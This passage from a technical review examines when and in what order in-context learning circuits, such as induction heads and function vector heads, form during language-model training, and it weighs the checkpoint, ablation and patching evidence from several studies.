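Once researchers have a measurement at every checkpoint, they may want to know whether it jumped or rose gradually. Minegishi and colleagues used a fixed threshold for the rise in accuracy over 100 steps. A change-point test instead divides the whole curve into segments and finds the division with the lowest cost:

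cost = Σ (value − average of its segment)² + penalty × number of breaks.

The penalty keeps the method from adding a break for every small fluctuation. The PELT algorithm can find the best division without trying every possibility.

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) measured how steeply the amount of linguistic information in the activations rises from one layer to the next in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Rahbar then used PELT, a change-point detection algorithm, to find when this steepness shifted during training. PELT placed a break at step 256, with an average steepness of 40 before it and 66 after. Rahbar had predicted a break when induction heads form, but this one came earlier. Pythia's neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 128 and 512, so the data can't date the change precisely. The result also comes from a single training run and needs replication.

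The test can report a break even when there was no jump. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 over ten checkpoints, by 0.1 each time. Treating the curve as one segment gives a squared error of 0.825, while dividing it in half gives 0.2, so with a small penalty the test would report a break. Researchers should therefore also fit a straight line and a smooth S-shaped curve, and call the change abrupt only if a step fits clearly better than both.

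### A protocol for one circuit

The two-head transformer of Minegishi and colleagues is a good model for combining these methods. Around step 30,000, one of its heads changes to the semi-context pattern, but the attention maps don't show whether the model also begins to answer differently. Researchers could first save the model every 2,000 steps, then repeat the run with more frequent checkpoints around any change.

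The researchers would begin with a behavioural test. They would move every label in the prompt one place along, so that no label stays next to its own item but the set of labels is the same. They would then compare the model's accuracy on these prompts with its accuracy on prompts where random labels replace the original ones. If the model does better with the moved labels, it is using the set of labels to answer. This result would show how the model behaves at that checkpoint, but not which circuit produces the behaviour.

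Next, researchers would measure each first-layer head's attention from the query to the labels. A rise in this attention shows only that the head can now bring more information from the labels to the query's position.

A causal test can show whether the model uses this information. At each checkpoint, the researchers would replace what each head brings from the labels with its average over many prompts, and measure how much accuracy falls on the prompts with moved labels. They would test each head separately and both together, in case one can compensate for the other. As a control, they would also replace what the heads bring from the items. If accuracy falls only when they replace the information from the labels, the model depends on the heads for that information at that checkpoint.

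With 10,000 test prompts, differences of about one percentage point could be due to chance. Suppose the results for the head that changes look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Step | Attention to labels | Accuracy gained from the labels | Accuracy lost when the route is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 0.15 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 28,000 | 0.16 | 1 point | 0 points |
| 30,000 | 0.38 | 1 point | 1 point |
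| 32,000 | 0.40 | 15 points | 14 points |
| 34,000 | 0.40 | 16 points | 15 points |

Attention changes between steps 28,000 and 30,000, but the model starts to depend on the labels only between steps 30,000 and 32,000. Using the attention pattern to date the circuit's formation would therefore give too early a date.

These checkpoints are too far apart to show whether either change was abrupt. The researchers would repeat the run, saving a checkpoint every 100 training steps from 28,000 to 32,000, and apply the change-point test to the accuracy lost when they block the route. If a step function fits clearly better than a line or a smooth curve, they can conclude that the circuit's contribution changed abruptly, at a resolution of about 100 training steps.

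So far, the protocol covers only one training run, and the random seed alone can determine which strategy a network learns, as it did near the threshold in the Markov-chain task. The researchers should repeat the protocol with, say, ten seeds and find the change points in each run separately, because averaging the curves first would blur jumps that happen at different steps. If, in all ten runs, attention changed before the model began to depend on the labels, the order would be unlikely to be a coincidence. If both orders were equally likely, this would happen in only about one of every 1,000 sets of ten runs.

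A consistent order still wouldn't show that the change in attention makes the later change possible. To test that, the researchers would have to clamp the head's attention to the labels from the start of training and see whether the model learns to use them sooner.

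## Do language models build their circuits in the same order?

In Minegishi and colleagues' in-context meta-learning task, a small transformer first uses the query alone, then the labels in the prompt, and finally whole item-label pairs. Researchers have tracked related mechanisms, though not these exact circuits, through the training of several language models. These models learn to copy early and develop more abstract ways of using the examples later. It is much less clear whether copying helps the later mechanisms form. Part of the order also seems to depend on the training data.

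### Attention in a finished model

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the full-context circuit in GPT2-XL, a language model with 48 layers. Each prompt had two film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a third without a label, all from a standard set of 872. In early layers, the labels attended most strongly to the words of their own reviews. In middle and late layers, the end of the prompt attended more to the labels. The two layers of the full-context circuit show the same two attention patterns in the same order.

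The match is encouraging but weak evidence for the same circuit. Minegishi and colleagues averaged the attention over all the heads in a layer, which hides what each head does. GPT2-XL has 25 heads per layer, so if one head puts all its attention on the labels and the others put none, the average is the same as if all 25 put 4% there. The early peak could also have a simpler cause, since heads in early layers often attend to nearby text and a label comes right after its review. Comparing labels with ordinary words in similar positions would show whether the labels draw more attention. The researchers also didn't ablate or patch anything, so the measurements don't show that this attention contributes to the answer.

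The order of the layers doesn't show the order of training either, because information passes through the early layers first whichever layer learned its function first. In the small transformer, the first layer attended to the labels during phase 2 and only later began to join them to their items. GPT2-XL may have developed in a similar way, but checking would require checkpoints from its training.

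### Which heads matter for few-shot tasks

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry the task to the end of the prompt. They compared the heads in 12 fully trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, then followed both types through the training of seven Pythia models.

Yin and Steinhardt gave every head two scores. The induction score is a version of the prefix-matching score, measured on a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens. The function vector score, which Todd and colleagues used to select their heads, measures how a head's average output affects the answer to prompts with shuffled labels. Yin and Steinhardt treated the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and the function vector heads, which is about 20 of each in a model with 1,024 heads.

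Few heads were both induction heads and function vector heads. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the rest had only 5–15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, the function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Todd and colleagues found similarly mixed results in GPT-J, where several of the heads with a large effect on the task attended to the labels in few-shot prompts but did not show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens.

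This relationship can distort an ablation experiment, because removing the heads with high induction scores also removes some that carry the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran their ablations in two ways. When they removed heads by score alone, removing function vector heads lowered accuracy most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads. They then repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of the other group intact. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it considerably.

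The two groups had similar effects in the model with 70 million parameters, but the gap between them widened in larger models. A result about induction heads in a small transformer may therefore not hold in a large one.

These findings seem to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in general. Much of the disagreement comes from how in-context learning is measured. When Yin and Steinhardt used the 2022 score, which compares the loss at the 500th and 50th tokens, they also found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above about 345 million parameters, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Predicting tokens late in a text and inferring a task from examples seem to depend on partly different heads.

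The selection method favours function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, which is also what the ablations measured, but they chose induction heads only for where they attend in random text. They used different tasks for choosing and testing the heads, which prevents overfitting to particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage. The ablations are good evidence that large models can do these tasks without many of their pure induction heads, but weaker evidence that matching and copying contribute little, since some heads may match in ways that random text doesn't reveal.

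### Heads that change roles

Yin and Steinhardt tested eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and their scores rose sharply. Function vector scores began to rise only around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and rose gradually until the end of training.

Many of the heads that became function vector heads started out as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were about as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

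The long gap between the two kinds of head may partly reflect how the researchers scored them. A head can attend to the right token in random text before the model knows anything about the world. But to get a high function vector score, a head needs later layers that can turn its output into the right answer. If a model hasn't yet learned that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, no head can make it answer "Cairo". Some heads might therefore carry information about the task well before step 16,000. Researchers could check this by scoring each checkpoint only on queries it already answers correctly when given intact examples.

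The one-way pattern is also less surprising because function vector scores were low everywhere until about step 16,000, so no head could have switched from that role to induction before then. Heads could still have made that switch in the remaining 127,000 steps, so the fact that none did is informative, but it would be more informative if both kinds of head had appeared at the same time.

One of Yin and Steinhardt's two explanations for the change is that the model first learns to copy by induction, and some heads then develop a more effective way to use the examples and gradually stop copying. This fits the timing, but it doesn't explain why other function vector heads had low induction scores throughout training.

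Alternatively, the heads may do both jobs. As a head learns the new job, its attention would become more varied, and its induction score would fall even though it still copies in some contexts. This would explain why the two scores are related. But removing function vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot, so a head doesn't seem to need both abilities to be useful.

Another possibility is that some of these heads still match and copy, but match on something more abstract. The induction score detects only exact repetition, so a head that learned to match "Egypt" with "Greece" because both are countries would score lower on random tokens while doing much the same computation. This may explain part of the fall in induction scores, but it can't fully explain function vectors, because copying "Athens" doesn't produce "Cairo".

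To test whether induction is a stepping stone, researchers need to intervene during training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads to see whether function vector heads still develop. Şahin and colleagues' model reached near-normal accuracy with weakened copying, which is evidence against strong copying being necessary. But the model could still copy to some extent, and its accuracy doesn't show whether it had function vector heads.

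Another useful test would be to ablate the induction heads at an early checkpoint. Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models began to improve around the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector scores rose. If ablating the induction heads made accuracy fall sharply at step 4,000 but had little effect at the end of training, the heads must have become less important during training. Yin and Steinhardt report these ablations only for finished models.

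### A lookup circuit for new labels

Some heads in language models do match on abstract categories. Andrew Gao and William Gao found them in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a preprint about few-shot classification with arbitrary labels. A prompt might pair "The train was late and crowded" with the label "bar" and "We laughed all evening" with "foo", then end with another complaint for the model to label. The model can already recognize a complaint, but it has to learn from the prompt that complaints go with "bar".

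In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the residual stream at each label's position comes to hold both the label and the class of the sentence before it. About twenty heads in the middle layers bring the class there. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, attend to positions whose class matches that of the new sentence and copy the labels from them. About two dozen other heads counteract a bias toward the most recent label.

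The keys contain the class and determine where a reader attends, while the values contain the label and determine what it copies. Gao and Gao tested this by changing either the labels or one of the sentences, then patching only the keys or only the values from the changed prompt into the original. The table shows the changes in margin for eight readers in Qwen3-4B. The margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats.

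| Change to the prompt | Patching the values | Patching the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two labels everywhere | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | +0.10 | −0.55 |

A negative number means the answer moved in the direction expected from the change. Swapping the labels affects the answer through the values, and changing a sentence affects it through the keys. This is strong evidence that the model keeps the two pieces of information separate, even though both are at the same position.

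Like the full-context circuit, this circuit first joins each label to what came before it. It then copies a label from the prompt, as an induction head does, but finds the label by class instead of by an exact match. It therefore can't explain how a model produces an answer that the prompt doesn't contain.

Another part of the circuit controls whether the model uses the labels. Sixteen heads in the early layers of Qwen3-4B detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, and Qwen3-4B answered only 10% of such prompts with a label. Llama-3.2-3B did so for 67%, so the strength of this control varies between models.

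### The order in OLMo-2

Gao and Gao also tested six checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model (1B) and five of the seven-billion-parameter model (7B). They used 60 prompts with four examples each. In 30 prompts, two labels appeared twice each, and in the other 30, four labels appeared once each.

| Ability | How they measured it | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | The top prediction is a label when labels repeat | Present at the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | Present at the first checkpoint (42 billion tokens) |
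| Withholding a label | The model rarely gives a label when none repeats | Appears between 315 and 839 billion tokens | Present at the first checkpoint |
| Selecting by class | The model prefers the right label to a wrong one when none repeats | Absent at every checkpoint, up to 4 trillion tokens | Present by 630 billion tokens |

They conclude that the circuit forms in this order, but they didn't observe the whole sequence in either model. The 7B model could already copy and withhold labels at its first checkpoint, so we can't tell which ability it learned first. The 1B model copied labels before it withheld them, but never selected by class. Combining the results gives the full order only if the larger model went through the same early stages as the smaller one.

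The 1B model shows a clear change between its third and fourth checkpoints. When no label repeated, it still gave a label for 60% of the prompts at the third, but for only 13% at the fourth. The evidence for class selection in the 7B model is weaker. At 630 billion tokens, its accuracy was 67%, or 20 of 30 prompts. If guessing gives 50%, a model that guessed would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The margin was still positive at the last checkpoint, which makes luck less likely.

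Only the copying stage has direct causal support. Ablating the heads that detect repeated labels removed the preference for those labels from the first checkpoint onwards. For the other two stages, the researchers only measured how the models answered.

The same ablation also suggests that the mechanism for withholding labels may change during training. In the trained 1B model, removing the repeat-detecting heads raised the share of prompts that received a label from 17% to 73%, even though no label repeated. In Qwen3-4B, removing them lowered that share. The 7B model resembled the 1B model at early checkpoints and Qwen3-4B once trained.

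The 1B model's failure to select by class is also hard to interpret. Gao and Gao attribute it to missing readers, but they tested the model only on prompts with one example per class, so no label repeated. Such prompts are difficult even for a better model: Qwen3-4B retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, compared with 96% with six. The OLMo-2 model might have done better with longer prompts. Its size alone is unlikely to explain the failure, because Gao and Gao found readers in a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters. They also tested six checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, but its answers were at chance throughout, so there is no independent confirmation of the order.

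### Does each stage need the one before?

Gao and Gao argue that the order follows from what each part depends on. A model can't control its copying before it can copy, and it can't match classes before the label positions contain the classes. Both points are reasonable, but they don't explain why withholding labels should come before selecting by class.

Their own experiment with a small transformer suggests that it doesn't have to. They trained a four-layer model with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task, with new labels in every prompt. The model learned the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 steps, and developed a similar lookup circuit with only one or two readers. But in all six runs, it answered equally well whether or not the labels repeated, and it had no mechanism for withholding labels. Looking up the label always gave the right answer in its training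 data, so withholding one would never have helped.

Gao and Gao then changed the data so that when no label repeated, the correct answer was a random label that did not appear among the examples. Looking up a label in those prompts was therefore never useful. Four of five runs learned the task, and all four developed a control that depended on repetition. The correct label had a margin of about 9 nats when labels repeated and about 2 when they didn't. To test this control, they shifted the model's activations along the direction that separated the two kinds of prompt. In two runs, this made the model treat some prompts with repeated labels as if no label repeated. The reverse shift worked in one of those runs and in one other, so the direction probably captures only part of the signal.

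This is good evidence that the training data determine whether the control forms. Most of the runs with the new data were longer, but one developed the control in the original 40,000 steps. The other runs selected by class without withholding labels, so withholding isn't a necessary step. Withholding may appear early in OLMo-2 because most ordinary text contains no examples to look up, and a model that often copied labels would make mistakes.

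### Timing across model sizes

Models of different sizes often learn a simple task after a similar amount of training. Tigges and colleagues compared Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. The models then learned to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The heads that copy the correct name in sentences about John and Mary appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned that task.

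Beyond a certain size, larger models learned these tasks no faster. On the task with names, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the pace of the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models can learn the tasks only as fast as the necessary heads form. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly that the heads and the abilities appeared together. The researchers also could not search for circuits in the two largest models because this required too much computation.

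The heads' behaviour could fade without the models losing any ability. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series (such as Friday after Thursday), became less prominent in the circuit that handles years, while the models' performance held up. A fall in a head's score therefore doesn't show that the model no longer uses the mechanism. Likewise, although some of the heads Yin and Steinhardt studied lost their high induction scores, the average score of each Pythia model's top induction heads stayed level or fell only slightly.

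The consistency across model sizes is encouraging for research on small models. But none of the tasks Tigges and colleagues studied requires a model to infer a relation from examples. On tasks that do, the relative importance of induction heads and function vector heads changed considerably with model size.

### Recognition and learning during pretraining

If a language model went through something like phases 2 and 3, it should first benefit from examples with random labels and only later learn from how items and labels are paired. The nearest test comes from work on task recognition and task learning, which *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated in finished models. Task recognition did not improve with larger models or more examples, while task learning emerged as models grew larger and improved with more examples.

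Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities during training in Pythia models and five others with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They measured recognition with randomly labelled examples, and learning with examples whose labels they replaced with meaningless symbols. They tested 17 checkpoints of each model and averaged accuracy over 16 classification datasets.

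They did not find a steady progression from recognition to learning. Instead, both accuracies fluctuated, and one often fell as the other rose. Wang and colleagues call this competition and count it whenever both accuracies change by more than one percentage point in opposite directions. Its intensity is

intensity = (fall in one accuracy) / (rise in the other).

For example, if accuracy with random labels falls by 3 points while accuracy with symbols rises by 6, the intensity is 0.5.

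Every model Wang and colleagues examined showed some competition, and in a few it occurred in more than half of the intervals between checkpoints. In larger Pythia models, competition began earlier but was less intense on average, with one exception. They suggest that larger models have more room for separate mechanisms.

These figures don't establish that the abilities compete, because two accuracies that fluctuate independently will move in opposite directions about half of the time. With 16 intervals, a model could easily show nine or ten such movements by chance. The link to performance is also uncertain. Across models, average intensity had a correlation of −0.59 with final few-shot accuracy. If this covers the eight models in the main comparison, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in eight. Within individual training runs, however, few-shot accuracy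 usually improved when the abilities moved in opposite directions (78% of the time in one model and 57% in another).

The checkpoints also start too late to show which ability came first. Wang and colleagues spaced them evenly, so in Pythia the first one after the start of training would fall near step 9,000, long after induction heads appear. Testing for a phase in which the model uses the labels but not their pairing with inputs would require checkpoints from the first few thousand steps.

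A change in behaviour may not require a new circuit. Gao and Gao tested four sizes of Qwen3 on prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and on the same prompts with the labels swapped. Half the sum of the two margins measures how strongly a model follows the examples, and half the difference measures how strongly it follows the labels' usual meanings. The table gives the results in nats.

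| Parameters | Follows the examples | Follows the meanings | Margin with exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

The smallest model already has readers and a working control for repeated labels, but the examples and the labels' meanings influence it about equally and cancel out. In larger models, the examples have more influence. The ability to follow swapped labels therefore seems to come from a shift in balance between mechanisms that the smallest model already has. A similar shift could make an ability appear during training, although these results come from fully trained models.

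### How strong the evidence is

To establish the order in which circuits for task inference form, a study would need frequent checkpoints, an intervention at each one, and a task whose answer isn't in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt come closest, because the function vector score is a causal measure, but they tested only eight checkpoints per model.

| Study and models | Checkpoints | Order found | Is the evidence causal? |
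|---|---|---|---|
| Minegishi and colleagues: GPT2-XL | Finished model only | None | No, it consists of attention patterns |
| Yin and Steinhardt: seven Pythia models, 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters | 8 per model | Induction heads, then function vector heads | Partly: patching shows when heads can restore the task, but not whether induction helps them form |
| Gao and Gao: OLMo-2 1B and 7B | 6 and 5 | Copying, then withholding, then selecting by class (combined from both models) | For copying only |
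| Tigges and colleagues: Pythia, circuits up to 2.8 billion parameters | 154 per model | Induction heads, then the ability to choose a later year; name-copying heads at about the same time as the task with names | Partly: patching identifies the circuits, but the link between heads and learning rests on timing |
| Wang and colleagues: Pythia and five other models | 17 per model | No fixed order between recognition and learning | No, it consists of accuracy measurements |
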